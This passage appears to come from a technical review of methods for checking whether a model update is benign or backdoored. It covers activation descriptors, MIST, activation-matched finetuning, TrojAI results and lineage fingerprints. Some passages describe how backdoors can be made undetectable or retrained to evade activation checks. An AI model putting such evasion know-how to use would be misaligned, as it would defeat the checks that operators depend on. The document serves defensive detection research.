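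Integration describes how long a trace's fluctuations last. For each trace, the researchers computed a running total of the centred values and cut it into windows of s tokens, with s equal to 4, 8, 16 or 32. They fitted a straight line to the running total in each window and measured its typical distance from the line, F(s). If F(s) grows in proportion to s^H, H is called the Hurst exponent. It is about 0.5 when values have no lasting correlation, and higher when a trace tends to stay above or below its mean for long stretches. The researchers averaged H over the 128 traces and converted it to a score, exp[−(H − 0.7)² / (2 × 0.15²)], which is highest at H = 0.7. They took this target from recordings of waking brains.

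Metastability, M, measures how much the units' coordination varies over the text. The researchers filtered each trace to keep only cycles of about 7 to 20 tokens, then found its phase θ, or how far through a cycle it was, at every token. R(t) is the length of the average of e^(iθ) across traces. It equals 1 when all traces are at the same point in their cycles and is close to 0 when they are scattered. M is the standard deviation of R(t) over the text.

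The index is the average of its two parts, each standardised over all 75 texts, 15 for each of five conditions. It therefore measures a text only relative to the others in the same experiment. A checker could not store an index value for an approved model and compare it with one from a separate experiment.

| Condition | What the researchers changed | H | M | Index (± standard error) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
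| Reasoning prompts | Nothing (the baseline) | 0.721 | 0.041 | 0.411 ± 0.077 |
| Head removal | The model: 12 of 16 attention heads gone from each of layers 20–23 | 0.722 | 0.039 | 0.167 ± 0.088 |
| Weight noise | The model: random noise in the weights of layers 20–23 | 0.717 | 0.040 | 0.191 ± 0.078 |
| Noisy sampling | The sampling: a much more random choice of tokens | 0.691 | 0.040 | −0.194 ± 0.063 |
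| Repetition | The prompt: a request to repeat a word or phrase, with slightly less random sampling | 0.672 | 0.039 | −0.575 ± 0.098 |

The index fell in all four altered conditions, but fell most in the two that left the weights unchanged. Asking the intact model to repeat itself lowered the index by 0.99, four times as much as removing the attention heads. Someone who saw only a low value could not tell whether somebody had modified the model or given it a different kind of prompt.

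Even if a checker keeps the prompts and sampling settings constant, the index separates damaged from intact models poorly. In the paper's statistical tests, neither head removal (p = 0.113) nor weight noise (p = 0.125) differed reliably from the baseline. If the scores follow normal distributions, the reported effect of head removal corresponds to an AUROC of about 0.66. The published figures are also inconsistent. The paper gives a t statistic of 2.48 for repetition against the baseline, but the means and standard errors in its results table imply about 7.9. Recalculating the head-removal effect from that table raises its AUROC only to about 0.71. This is a weak result for damage much more severe than fine-tuning, which usually leaves a model able to do most of what it did before.

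The researchers also recorded layers before the damaged ones. In a transformer, layer 10 receives no input from layer 20, so if both versions had processed a fixed text, all 128 traces would have been identical and the index would not have changed. The damage affected the recordings only because the altered upper layers produced different tokens, which the lower layers then processed. Ugail and Howard acknowledge that their index measures such propagated effects. When they used only layers 1 and 4, the model with missing heads scored higher than the intact one, 0.444 against 0.196. Someone who doesn't know where a model was modified would need to record layers up to and including the last one.

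If 128 phases were independent and random, R(t) would have a standard deviation of √((4 − π) / (4 × 128)), or about 0.041. The measured values of M range from 0.039 to 0.041, so this half of the index may contain very little real coordination. Shifting the traces in time relative to one another and recomputing R(t) would show how much of M remains without that coordination.

The target of 0.7 is another problem, because changing it can reverse a result. La Quang, Ugail and colleagues (2026), in *Training Deep Visual Networks Beyond Loss and Accuracy*, applied the same index to image classifiers, using one value per layer for each epoch (one pass through the training data). In their main result, integration was high (0.83 to 0.98) in six networks trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in 10 classes, and low (0.06 to 0.30) in three trained on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes. Moving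 the target from 0.7 to 0.5 reversed the order, with averages of 0.28 for CIFAR-10 and 0.52 for CIFAR-100. The researchers trained each network only once, and the series had only 25 to 58 points. Every CIFAR-100 run was also longer than every CIFAR-10 run, so series length could account for some of the difference. A checker would do better to store H itself than a score that depends on a target from another field.

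### Keeping the text fixed

Sampling also complicates comparisons between models that write their own text, because it can change how a descriptor responds to fine-tuning. *A Tale of Two Structures* (2025) reports that text from instruction-tuned models, which are trained further to follow requests, has a higher Hurst exponent than text from the original models, but only at low sampling temperatures, which make the choice of tokens less random.

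Du and Tanaka-Ishii (2025), in *Correlation Dimension of Auto-Regressive Large Language Models*, avoided this problem in much of their work by running different models on the same encyclopedia articles. At each position, they recorded a vector of the model's log-probabilities for the next token. They computed S(ε), the share of pairs of positions whose vectors lay within a distance ε of each other. If S(ε) grows in proportion to ε^d for small ε, then d is the correlation dimension. It depends on how often the model's predictions come close to earlier ones.

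Rounding the weights to as few as 4 bits changed this dimension by less than 3% on average. The content of the text had a much larger effect, with openly repetitive passages giving 1.83 and the encyclopedia articles 6.27. Insensitivity to rounding would be an advantage in a change fingerprint if the user regards quantisation as harmless, but a fault if the aim were to catch a provider who quantises a model without saying so.

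The dimension did respond to larger changes in the weights. As the Pythia models trained, it fell, rose and fell again, while prediction error decreased steadily. In the two smallest models, it then jumped to about 8 near the end of training, as they became worse at repeating a sequence of symbols from their input. This is good evidence that a dynamical measure on a fixed text can detect changes that average error misses. But Du and Tanaka-Ishii measured outputs instead of internal units, and the weights change much more during original training than in a typical fine-tune.

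### A dimension from one neuron

Karlov and Kravatskiy (2026), in *What Can a Time Series of Loss, Weight Norm, or Neuron Activation…*, estimated a similar dimension from a single series of numbers. They began by collecting values of the series into delay vectors. Each vector holds E values spaced τ steps apart:

(x(t), x(t + τ), …, x(t + (E − 1)τ))

For a sine wave, with E = 2 and a delay of a quarter of a cycle, these vectors trace a circle. A circle is one-dimensional, so a single number, the phase, gives the wave's position. A signal made of two unrelated rhythms requires two phases, and its delay vectors spread over a surface if E is large enough. Under certain mathematical conditions, delay vectors from one part of a system reproduce the shape of the path that the whole system follows, so a single neuron might carry information about an entire network.

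To estimate the dimension, the researchers took each of the n delay vectors in turn and found its k nearest neighbours, at distances r₁ ≤ r₂ ≤ … ≤ rₖ. They excluded vectors from nearly the same moment, which are close to one another merely because the series is continuous. The estimate is

d = (n(k − 1) − 1) / Σ ln(rₖ / rⱼ),

where the sum covers all n vectors and j = 1, …, k − 1. On a curve, the distance to the jth neighbour is roughly proportional to j, so the logarithms average about 1 and d is close to 1. On a surface, the distance grows only as √j, which halves the logarithms and doubles d.

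In a test on signals made of four tones, the method's estimate was 1.11 when the tones were harmonics of one note, and so repeated together, and 3.92 when their frequencies were unrelated. Both signals had four peaks in their frequency spectrum, with the same amplitudes, so spectral entropy would hardly distinguish them.

The researchers then trained recurrent networks of 256 neurons to draw a figure eight repeatedly. The networks were chaotic at the start. Training adjusted their output weights, which affect the neurons because each network feeds its output back into itself. After training, the researchers held the weights fixed, let each network run by itself, and recorded one neuron. Across five networks, the estimate ranged from 3.56 to 5.07 before training and from 1.08 to 1.13 afterwards. The networks' complete hidden states confirmed the result, returning to almost the same point after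 each cycle in all five.

This is the clearest evidence that an order-dependent summary of one unit can respond to a change in a network's weights, but the setting is still far from the proposed use. Training turned chaos into a regular cycle, whereas fine-tuning may barely change a language model's behaviour. The recurrent networks also produced their own rhythm, and each estimate used 4,096 steps. With the same settings, the calculation needs at least 409 steps to find enough neighbours, and it works well only if the trace keeps returning to earlier states. A transformer's trace depends mostly on the text, which may never repeat in this way.

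Even when the estimate responds, its value can be hard to interpret. In a related experiment with larger networks, three unrelated tones gave an average of 6.37 and four gave 5.62, although the four-tone task has more independent rhythms. *Detecting Trojaned DNNs via Spectral Regression Analysis* cites earlier work showing that individual neurons' activations vary greatly when developers retrain a network, so a large change in one neuron may be harmless.

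### Simple measures as competitors

Karlov and Kravatskiy also tested whether the dimension estimate could reveal interventions during training, and compared it with simpler measures. They applied all of these to the weight norm (the square root of the sum of all squared weights), recorded at every training step. The weight norm summarises the whole network rather than one unit, and only someone with access to the training run can record it. But the comparison includes measures closely related to several descriptors in the proposal.

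The researchers trained a small image classifier on CIFAR-10 for 10,000 updates. At update 4,000 they froze some layers, set a share of the weights to zero (pruning), or reduced the learning rate, which controls the size of each update. They computed every measure in windows of 1,000 values and raised an alarm when a measure's recent median differed enough from the preceding one, using thresholds set on separate runs. The test covered 28 strong interventions and 16 comparison records, which came from normal training, training with larger batches, and rescaled or smoothed copies of normal records.

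| Measure of the weight norm | Interventions detected (of 28) | False alarms (of 16) | Median delay in updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average absolute change per step | 27 | 0 | 500 |
| The same, divided by the standard deviation | 28 | 0 | 1,500 |
| Dimension estimate | 27 | 0 | 1,000 |
| Sample entropy (how rarely short patterns recur) | 28 | 4 | 1,500 |
| Crossings of a fitted trend line | 15 | 5 | 1,000 |
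| Spectral entropy | 4 | 2 | 2,750 |
| Lag-1 correlation around the trend line | 0 | 0 | None detected |

The average absolute change detected as many interventions as the dimension estimate, in half the time. When the researchers varied the moment of the intervention, it detected all 30 without a false alarm. The dimension estimate detected 19 of the 30, raised an alarm too early in 6 cases, and raised alarms in 5 of 10 runs where nothing had changed.

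The measures most similar to the proposed descriptors did worst. Lag-1 correlation separated intervention runs from comparison runs with an AUROC of only 0.48, so it would have failed with any threshold. This shows that a descriptor can depend on order and still miss a drastic intervention. Lag-1 correlation might still work on a neuron's trace along a text, because here it was computed on a weight norm, which drifts smoothly, so the correlation between neighbouring values usually can't change much.

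In another test, reordering the weight-norm values in a way that roughly preserved their frequency spectrum lowered the dimension estimate's AUROC from 0.93 to 0.68. This suggests that some of the evidence of an intervention was in the order of the values but not in the spectrum. Spectral entropy, band energy and autocorrelation would miss that evidence because they depend only on the spectrum.

A drop in the dimension estimate also gave little indication of its cause. The estimate fell by 18.5% when the researchers froze every layer except the final classification layer, by 12.7% when they pruned half the weights, and by 11.5% when they divided the learning rate by 100. To distinguish freezing from pruning, they had to examine the weight updates. The effective number of directions in which the weights moved fell by 43.5% after freezing but rose by 14.7% after pruning. Milder interventions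 were harder to detect. Freezing only the first two layers lowered the dimension estimate by 1.8%.

The researchers then applied the same alarm rule, without retuning it, to ResNet-18, a larger classifier with a different architecture. The rule detected all six runs in which they froze every layer except the last, three starting from random weights and three from pretrained weights, and it raised no false alarms. It missed pruning and reductions in the learning rate.

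### Many spectral features at once

Combining many features might work better than relying on one. *Detecting Neural Network Failures Through Spectral Analysis of Internal Activations* (Arunan, 2026) combines many in a system called Self-Detecting Neural Networks, designed to predict when an image classifier will mislabel a picture. The classifier's weights stay fixed, so the system looks for failures on individual inputs rather than changes to the model.

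The classifier is a ResNet-50 with 94% accuracy on CIFAR-10. At five points in the network, the system flattens each channel's two-dimensional activation map into a sequence, so position in the image takes the place of time. It then computes three groups of features: short-time Fourier features, which describe the frequencies in successive short stretches of the sequence; wavelet features, which measure variation at several scales; and the mean, variance, skewness and kurtosis. A second network, with 1.3 million weights, is trained on examples to estimate the probability of failure from these features.

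Three training runs that differed only in their random seed gave AUROCs of 50.0%, 90.9% and 96.2%, so one detector did no better than guessing. The average was 79.0%, with a standard deviation of 25.3 points. A preliminary test on ResNet-18 gave 51.9%. Training and evaluation both use the classifier's mistakes on the validation set, and the paper does not describe splitting these mistakes between the two, so even the good results may be too optimistic.

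The competing methods also performed suspiciously badly. The classifier's confidence gave an AUROC of 50.5%, although classifiers are usually less confident when they are wrong. A method based on the distance from typical activations scored 32.7%, so reversing its answers would have given 67.3%, better than any other competitor. These weak baselines make it hard to judge how much the signal processing contributed.

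Arunan attributes the detector's success to "spectral drift", the distance between the Fourier features of successive layers. The average drift was 6.99 for misclassified pictures and 6.86 for correctly classified ones, with a standard deviation of about 1 in both groups. The difference is statistically significant because the test used about 10,000 pictures, but the effect size of 0.16 standard deviations corresponds to an AUROC of only about 0.55. A significant average difference would not be enough for a tamper alarm either, because a checker has to judge each update individually.

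Removing the Fourier features raised the AUROC from 90.9% to 95.8%, while removing the wavelet features lowered it to 87.1% and removing the four statistical moments lowered it to 88.3%. These comparisons used one seed, and the versions trained for different lengths of time. Changing only the seed could move the result by 46 points, so these differences of three to five points are weak evidence of which features matter.

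For a tamper check on a fixed text, the simplest alternative to descriptors is to subtract one version's traces from the other's, value by value. Subtraction detects any difference in the recorded activity, even when the descriptors are the same. Descriptors would need another advantage to be worth using, such as a much smaller stored reference or less sensitivity to harmless updates.

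## Judging whether an update is benign or carries a backdoor

A difference between two versions of a model is hard to interpret without knowing how much harmless updates change the model. MIST, the method in *Detecting Trojaned DNNs via Spectral Regression Analysis*, measures this by simulating clean updates, then tests whether a new update is unusual among them. MIST summarizes activations as histograms of their values, so its results are evidence about compact activation summaries but not about dynamical descriptors.

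MIST is meant for an organisation that trained a model on trusted data and later fine-tunes it on data that nobody has fully inspected, such as user feedback, which may contain poisoned examples. MIST needs the original training data, a set of clean test images and the earlier version of the model, all of which the organisation still has.

### Simulating clean updates

The benign reference distribution comes from repeating these steps:

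1. Split the trusted training data at random into two equal halves.
2. Train a new network from scratch on one half, then fine-tune it on the other. This gives a "before" and an "after" version of a network whose update is certainly clean.
3. Run both versions on the clean test images. For each class of image, collect one layer's pre-activations (the neurons' values before the activation function) on the images that the version assigns to that class.
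4. Scale the values to lie between −1 and 1, count how many fall into each of a fixed number of intervals, and divide by the total. The result is one histogram per class and version.
5. For each class, compute the L2 distance between the two histograms, which is the square root of the sum of squared differences.

For example, if a class's histogram changes from 0.1, 0.4, 0.4, 0.1 to 0.1, 0.3, 0.4, 0.2, two intervals each differ by 0.1 and the distance is √0.02, or about 0.14. The researchers repeated the steps 15 times. With ten classes, this gives a table of 15 rows and ten columns that shows how far clean updates usually move each class's histogram.

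### Scoring a new update

To judge a real update, the checker computes the same distances between the approved model and the new one. This gives a list x with one distance per class. MIST compares x with the table's average row, μ, and its covariance matrix, Σ, which records how much each class's distance varies and how the classes vary together. The score is the squared Mahalanobis distance:

D² = (x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ)

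Suppose there are two classes, and clean updates give each an average distance of 0.10, with a standard deviation of 0.02 and a correlation of 0.9 between the two distances. An update with a distance of 0.14 for both classes is two standard deviations above average in each, but D² is only 4.2 because the distances usually rise together. Distances of 0.14 and 0.06 are also two standard deviations from average, but D² is 80 because clean updates hardly ever raise one distance while lowering the other.

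If clean distances follow a normal distribution with a known mean and covariance, D² follows a chi-squared distribution with one degree of freedom per class. MIST raises an alarm when D² exceeds the 0.999 quantile of that distribution, which should happen for one clean update in 1,000. For two classes the threshold is 13.8, so the update with distances of 0.14 and 0.14 passes and the one with 0.14 and 0.06 triggers the alarm.

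The score also rises when a model changes less than usual. In this example, both distances are 0 for an exact copy of the approved model, so D² is 26.3 and MIST would wrongly report a backdoor. A checker could avoid this by comparing file digests first and counting only distances above the average.

The scoring step would work equally well with other summaries. For a language model, which has no short list of image classes, a checker could use one descriptor distance per layer and build the reference table from those distances.

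### How well it worked

The researchers tested MIST on ResNet-18 image classifiers with four datasets: CIFAR-10 (everyday objects), SVHN (house numbers), GTSRB (traffic signs) and CelebA (faces, sorted by make-up, smile and whether the mouth is open). They used eight published attacks, whose triggers ranged from a visible patch to a slight warping of the whole picture. They repeated each experiment ten times with different splits of the data.

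| Dataset | Classes | AUROC of the distances | Backdoors caught (of 80) | Clean models flagged (of 10) | Caught after an extra clean update (of 80) | Flagged after an extra clean update (of 10) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 0.99 | 77 | 0 | 76 | 1 |
| SVHN | 10 | 0.96 | 72 | 0 | 77 | 2 |
| GTSRB | 43 | 1.00 | 80 | 0 | 80 | 2 |
| CelebA | 8 | 0.85 | 57 | 0 | 64 | 1 |

MIST averaged 0.95 for both AUROC and accuracy at a fixed threshold. The accuracy is slightly inflated because the tests for all eight attacks appear to reuse the same ten clean models per dataset, so each clean model that MIST correctly passes is counted eight times. Counting every model once gives an accuracy of 0.91. MIST did worst on CelebA, where it missed 23 of the 80 backdoors, which the researchers attribute to the variety of the images.

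They then inserted one more clean update before the one under test, without rebuilding the reference table. (The paper's column headings for this experiment are out of order, and the figures above follow the order that fits its accuracies.) MIST caught slightly more backdoors than before, but it flagged 6 of the 40 clean models (15%), although the threshold was supposed to flag 0.1%. Accuracy fell to 0.89. A customer who takes monthly updates would face this problem by the second month unless someone rebuilt the reference from the latest approved version.

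Three competing detectors had average accuracies of 0.75 (FeatuRE), 0.73 (ABS) and 0.64 (Neural Cleanse). All three look for a trigger that would make a single model misbehave, so they didn't use the trusted earlier version. MIST's lead may therefore come from comparing the update with that version rather than from using histograms. A more informative comparison would have included a detector that used the same 15 clean updates with a simpler summary, such as each layer's average activation or the change in the model's outputs.

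MIST used only the last convolutional layer. In preliminary tests, adding other layers consistently made detection worse, though the paper gives no figures. The researchers suspect the extra layers added noise. A checker who records every layer of a language model could have the same problem.

All the harmless updates in these experiments used random halves of the same dataset. A real update might add a new language or a new kind of document, and the experiments didn't test how MIST would score that. The paper also doesn't report the learning rate or the number of passes through the data for either the clean or the poisoned updates. If these settings differed, MIST may have partly detected that difference rather than the backdoor.

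### Fifteen updates and 43 classes

A covariance matrix for 43 classes has 946 distinct entries, but 15 clean updates provide only 645 numbers. After subtracting the average, the 15 updates can vary in at most 14 independent directions, so the estimated variance is zero in at least 29 others. Σ therefore has no inverse, and D² is undefined.

MIST handles this with a method by Ledoit and Wolf (2004), in *A well-conditioned estimator for large-dimensional covariance matrices*. It replaces the estimated matrix S with a weighted average,

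(1 − ρ)S + ρvI,

where v is the average variance across classes, I is the identity matrix, and the data determine the weight ρ, which lies between 0 and 1. This is called shrinkage, because it pulls the estimate towards a simple matrix in which all classes have equal variance and no correlation. The 29 empty directions now have a variance of ρv, so the matrix has an inverse. But that value comes from the formula, as the clean updates contain no information about those directions.

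MIST nevertheless did best on GTSRB, the dataset with 43 classes. The distances on that dataset already separated clean from backdoored models perfectly, so the details of the covariance probably made little difference. This is encouraging for detecting large backdoors, but it does not show that the score would reliably detect small ones.

When descriptors have very different scales, shrinking their variances toward the average can hide changes in the small-scale ones. Suppose that across clean updates, the change in kurtosis has a variance of 100 and the change in lag-1 autocorrelation has a variance of 0.0001. The average variance is about 50, so shrinkage with ρ = 0.2 raises the variance for autocorrelation to about 10, a standard deviation of 3.2. Autocorrelation can change by at most 2, so even the largest possible change would look ordinary. Dividing each descriptor by its own standard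 deviation before shrinkage prevents this.

The chi-squared threshold is also too low when the covariance is estimated from only a few updates. The statistics software company PRIMER-e explains in its guide to control charts that the chi-squared limit is correct when the true covariance is known, but an estimated covariance calls for a limit based on the F distribution. For ten classes and a 0.1% false alarm rate, the chi-squared threshold is 29.6. If the mean and covariance come from 15 clean updates without shrinkage, that threshold would flag about half of all harmless updates, and keeping false alarms at 0.1% would require a threshold of about 804.

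MIST flagged none of its 40 clean models after a single update, so shrinkage evidently lowered the scores a great deal. But the shrunken scores don't follow either distribution exactly, so the 0.999 in the formula is no longer a measured false-alarm rate. With no alarms in 40 clean models, the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as 7%, at 95% confidence.

### Cheaper reference distributions

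Training 15 small image classifiers from scratch is feasible. Doing the same with a large language model would mean repeating pretraining, the stage that uses the most compute, 15 times with data that a customer rarely has. A method that takes less compute is to fine-tune the approved model several times on trusted data.

Khilar did this for small language models, although the scores came from weights rather than activations. Five clean fine-tunes of the same base model, plus one more as a reference, were enough to build the comparison. The clean fine-tunes did not need to use the same task as the suspect. By contrast, one detector of poisoned adapters needed 400 benign and 100 poisoned examples for each base model.

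Khilar's method scores each token in the vocabulary by how strongly the fine-tune's weight changes act on it. These scores correlated at 0.78 between two unrelated clean fine-tunes, so most of what they measured came from the shared base model. Khilar therefore subtracted each token's average score across pairs of clean models and divided by the standard deviation of those scores. To avoid dividing by very small numbers, the method raises the lowest fifth of the standard deviations to a common minimum, much like shrinkage. In one test, the adjusted scores recovered part of the trigger in all three models, while the raw scores did so in none.

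The reference also has to match how the suspect model was trained. When Khilar tested six clean models, the method flagged two that had been fine-tuned at a quarter of the usual learning rate, though their scores were only 5% and 6% above the threshold. Rescaling each model's weight changes to a standard size removed both false alarms, and the method still detected every backdoored model in that test. For activation descriptors, the simplest precaution would be to vary the learning rate, amount of data and length of training among the clean updates to cover the range a supplier might use.

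*Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) summarises a US intelligence research programme that tested many backdoor detectors. Many of them were extremely sensitive to settings such as the learning rate and the number of passes through the data. Weight analysis worked best on small models for which clean reference models existed, and good reference models became harder to produce as the programme moved to large language models.

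A customer who suspects the supplier can pay others to repeat the update. *Backdoor Detection through Replicated Execution of Outsourced Training* (2025) describes an approach in which several independent companies perform the same update and the customer measures the distances between the results. The paper assumes that the companies do not collude, so honest results should resemble each other and a backdoored one should differ from them. It recommends distances that reflect behaviour, such as differences in outputs on clean test data, over distances between weights. Replication would not expose poisoned data, because honest companies that train on the same poisoned examples would all install the same backdoor.

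Another option is to build the reference model from the suspect model's own activations. Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, trained a public model to reproduce the suspect's activations on about 10,000 ordinary prompts. The copy should learn the suspect's normal processing but not a backdoor that those prompts never trigger. They then ran both models on 518 groups of ten new prompts and looked for groups on which the activations still differed. For models with 7 to 9 billion weights, the method took roughly as much compute as a short fine-tuning run.

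In one test model, the backdoor produced a Voldemort quotation whenever a user professed an obsession with Harry Potter. Ordinary prompts about Harry Potter did not trigger it, but the difference between the models on those prompts was still 6.1 standard deviations above normal. In all eight backdoored models, prompts containing the actual trigger scored at least 7.0. Testing prompts on related topics helps little when the trigger is an arbitrary string of characters, which has no related topic.

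This reference identifies the prompts that are unusual for one model, but it does not show whether the model itself is unusual compared with harmless models. Some prompts will rank highest for any suspect model. Qwen2.5, a released model not known to contain a backdoor, scored 5.0 on politically sensitive questions about China. Haselhorst and colleagues acknowledge that they have no formal way to distinguish tampering from harmless differences in how models learned to refuse requests.

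Reese and colleagues report success with a related method, which trains several "student" models to imitate the suspect and tests how far they differ from it. They also found that clean models can contain "natural" backdoors. A classifier that has mostly seen cows on grass may learn to treat grass as a sign of a cow, and an attacker could exploit this shortcut as they would a planted trigger. Detectors often flagged such models, which is a false alarm if the question is whether somebody tampered with the model, even though the weakness is real.

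A reference set of ordinary fine-tunes may also leave out the most useful control, a set of clean models that saw the trigger phrase in training but learned to answer normally. Without this control, a method that compares an update only with its base may simply be responding to whatever the fine-tuning data contained. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) compares backdoored versions of Qwen3.5-4B with their base model, and presents its score as a way to rank methods rather than as a detector. Khilar included something similar to the clean-model control by training each backdoored model on decoy phrases, which shared words with the trigger but came with honest answers.

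### How many clean updates are enough

A checker can avoid assuming a normal distribution by setting the threshold at the highest score among m clean updates. If the true false-alarm rate at some threshold is α, the chance that all m scores fall below it is (1 − α)^m. For 95% confidence that the rate is no higher than α, this chance must be at most 0.05, which gives

m ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − α).

*Distribution-free false-alarm calibration and chance-corrected spatial evaluation for industrial anomaly detection* (2026) uses this formula for factory inspection. Claiming a false-alarm rate of 1% requires 299 clean cases, and by the same formula 0.1% requires 2,995. With fifteen clean updates, the lowest rate that can be claimed is about 18%, and with five it is 45%. The cases must also be independent and representative. Khilar's five clean models form ten pairs, but the pairs are not independent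 because each model appears in four of them.

Few checkers have the compute to run 299 fine-tunes of a large model. The others can either assume a particular distribution, as MIST does, or accept not knowing the false-alarm rate precisely. A larger reference set would take less compute with small adapters, but it would represent full fine-tuning only if both kinds of update changed the descriptors in similar ways.

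### Thousands of comparisons

The checker will get more false alarms if it tests every unit separately. One layer with 4,096 units and 8 descriptors per unit gives 32,768 comparisons. If each has a 0.001 chance of a false alarm, a harmless update will produce about 33 alarms on average. Correlation between units doesn't change this average, but correlated units tend to trigger alarms together. One harmless update might therefore produce five alarms and another a hundred, so a count of 50 isn't enough to make an update suspicious.

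The average would be higher still if the reference contained only a few clean updates. A common rule sets the 0.001 threshold at 3.29 standard deviations, which assumes that the checker knows the standard deviation exactly. If the checker estimates it from 15 clean updates, the true false-alarm rate is about 0.0066 per comparison, even when the values are normally distributed, which gives more than 200 false alarms on average.

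Stricter thresholds can limit false alarms. To keep the chance of any false alarm below 1%, the checker could divide 0.01 by 32,768 and allow each comparison a false-alarm rate of about 0.0000003. Confirming that rate directly would take nearly ten million clean updates.

A better method is to reduce all the comparisons to one score and calibrate it. Khilar takes the largest standardised value for each token across the layers tested, then computes the same maximum for every pair of clean models. This accounts for the number of comparisons and the correlations between them. For descriptors, the checker could record the largest deviation each held-out clean update produces across the network, and flag a new update only if its largest deviation is higher than these. A change spread thinly over many units might pass this test, so the checker could also calibrate an average deviation in the same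 way and correct for running two tests.

### When malicious updates are rare

Even an accurate detector will raise mostly false alarms if few updates are malicious. Suppose a model hub checks 10,000 updates, of which 10 contain a backdoor, with a detector that catches 95% of backdoors and flags 1% of harmless updates. On average, it will catch 9.5 backdoors and flag 99.9 of the 9,990 harmless updates, so only about 9% of its alarms will be real.

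Lowering the false-alarm rate to 0.1% would make about half of the alarms real. At the 15% that MIST reached after an extra clean update, the hub would have nearly 1,500 false alarms, and fewer than 1% of all alarms would be real. Catching more backdoors would hardly help, because even a detector that caught all 10 would raise only 10 true alarms.

At a false-alarm rate of 1%, a customer who receives one update a month would see a false alarm about once in eight years. That is a tolerable amount of work, although each alarm would still have only a 9% chance of being real if malicious updates were equally rare. An alarm could justify a closer inspection, such as a search for the trigger, but not an accusation against the supplier.

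These calculations depend on how often a detector flags clean models, a figure many studies omit. Pichler, Romanelli and colleagues (2024) observe in *On the (In)feasibility of ML Backdoor Detection as an Hypothesis Testing Problem* that almost all defences are evaluated only on backdoored models.

### Backdoors that stay hidden

A low score does not prove that a model is safe. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) shows that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, an attacker can in theory plant a backdoor that leaves no detectable trace on clean inputs.

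Pichler and colleagues proved a related statistical limit for cases where the variety of possible training examples is unlimited. For any detector, some combination of clean data and backdoor reduces it to guessing, even if it has the training data and the exact distribution of clean data. A practical detector must therefore assume something about the attack. MIST assumes that poisoning shifts the histograms of clean images, while a descriptor-based check would assume that it disturbs the traces of ordinary text.

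Defenders have a better chance against backdoors that enter a model only through the labels of poisoned training data. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) shows that a defender can reconstruct the rule that recognises the trigger if they have the weights and as many labelled examples of the trigger as the attacker used. But a customer who has just received an update will seldom have such examples.

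Hiding a backdoor from detection can make it less effective. Haselhorst and colleagues retrained their Harry Potter backdoor with a penalty for moving the model's activations away from those of the public model. The strongest penalty they tried, applied to both ordinary prompts and prompts close to the trigger, lowered the score for Harry Potter prompts from 3.2 standard deviations to 0.9, but the backdoor then responded to only 13% of its triggers, down from all of them. They tried this on only one backdoor, and none of the eight attacks used to test MIST was designed to keep its histograms unchanged.

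## Recognising a model's descendants after modification

A fine-tuned model usually keeps much of its parent's internal activity, which helps a developer who suspects that a model released as new is a slightly altered copy. Two lineage fingerprints, FNF and TrFP, are closer to the proposed descriptors than most published methods are, because FNF tracks activity across tokens and TrFP tracks it across layers.

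### Groups of units that rise and fall together

FNF borrows a method from brain imaging. Researchers record activity at thousands of places in the brain and look for networks, which are groups of places whose activity rises and falls together. *Brain-Inspired Exploration of Functional Networks and Key Neurons in Large Language Models* (Liu, Gao and colleagues, 2025) applied this method to language models, treating each neuron as a place and each token as a moment. Silencing certain networks, which typically contained less than 2% of the neurons, badly damaged the models' performance.

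*FNF* turns such networks into a comparison between two models:

1. Run both models on the same ten encyclopedia passages and record every hidden-state coordinate at the output of a layer. For each model, this gives a table with one row per token and one column per unit.
2. Split each table into 64 components by independent component analysis. This algorithm treats the recorded signals as mixtures and looks for underlying patterns that are as statistically independent as possible. Each component gives every unit a weight.
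3. Keep only the units with the largest weights in each component. These units form one network.
4. For each passage, average the activity of a network's units at every token. The result is the network's time course.
5. Compute the rank correlation between every time course from one model and every time course from the other, and average it over the ten passages. Rank correlation measures whether two series tend to rise and fall together, regardless of their scale.
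6. Take the largest of the 64 × 64 correlations as the score.

The paper counts correlations above 0.5 as strong.

| Models compared | Relationship | Score |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA2-7B and its chat version | Parent and child | 0.949 |
| Qwen2.5-7B and its Instruct version | Parent and child | 0.958 |
| LLaMA2-7B-chat and Vicuna | Vicuna is LLaMA2 after 370 million more tokens | 0.596 |
| LLaMA2-7B-chat and Chinese-LLaMA-2 | LLaMA2 after 13 billion more tokens | 0.964 |
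| LLaMA2-7B-chat and Code Llama | LLaMA2 after 500 billion more tokens | 0.918 |
| LLaMA2-7B-chat and Llemma | LLaMA2 after 700 billion more tokens | 0.833 |
| LLaMA2-7B-chat and Amber | Same architecture, trained separately | 0.302 |
| LLaMA2-7B-chat and OpenLLaMA | Same architecture, trained separately | 0.206 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and LLaMA3-8B | Unrelated | 0.377 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and ChatGLM3-6B | Unrelated | 0.173 |

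These scores separate descendants from unrelated models, but they don't measure how much a model has changed. Vicuna had the lowest score of the four heavier fine-tunes despite having the least extra training. The comparison with the chat version complicates this example, since two models derived from the same parent can differ from each other more than either differs from the parent.

Taking the largest correlation works well for tracing lineage, because one well-preserved network is enough to reveal a common origin. But it is a poor way to detect tampering, since the other 63 networks could change completely without lowering the score.

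The score hardly depends on the order of the tokens, although the paper describes the networks' activity as a dynamic property. Shuffling the rows of both recordings in the same way would leave every correlation unchanged. FNF therefore shows that activity matched token by token carries information about ancestry, but it offers little support for autocorrelation or spectral entropy, which such a shuffle would change.

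The networks may also depend on the text. Liu and colleagues built ten template networks from many texts, then looked for similar networks in single texts of four kinds. They found 2,716 matches in GPT-2 but only 19 in the larger ChatGLM3-6B. They suspect that ten components were too few for the larger model. FNF uses 64 components.

### Similar activity without common ancestry

REEF (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2024), an older method and the usual point of comparison, compares hidden states directly. Zhang, Liu and colleagues ran models on 200 samples from TruthfulQA, a set of questions that people often answer with popular misconceptions. In most tests they used the hidden states at layer 18.

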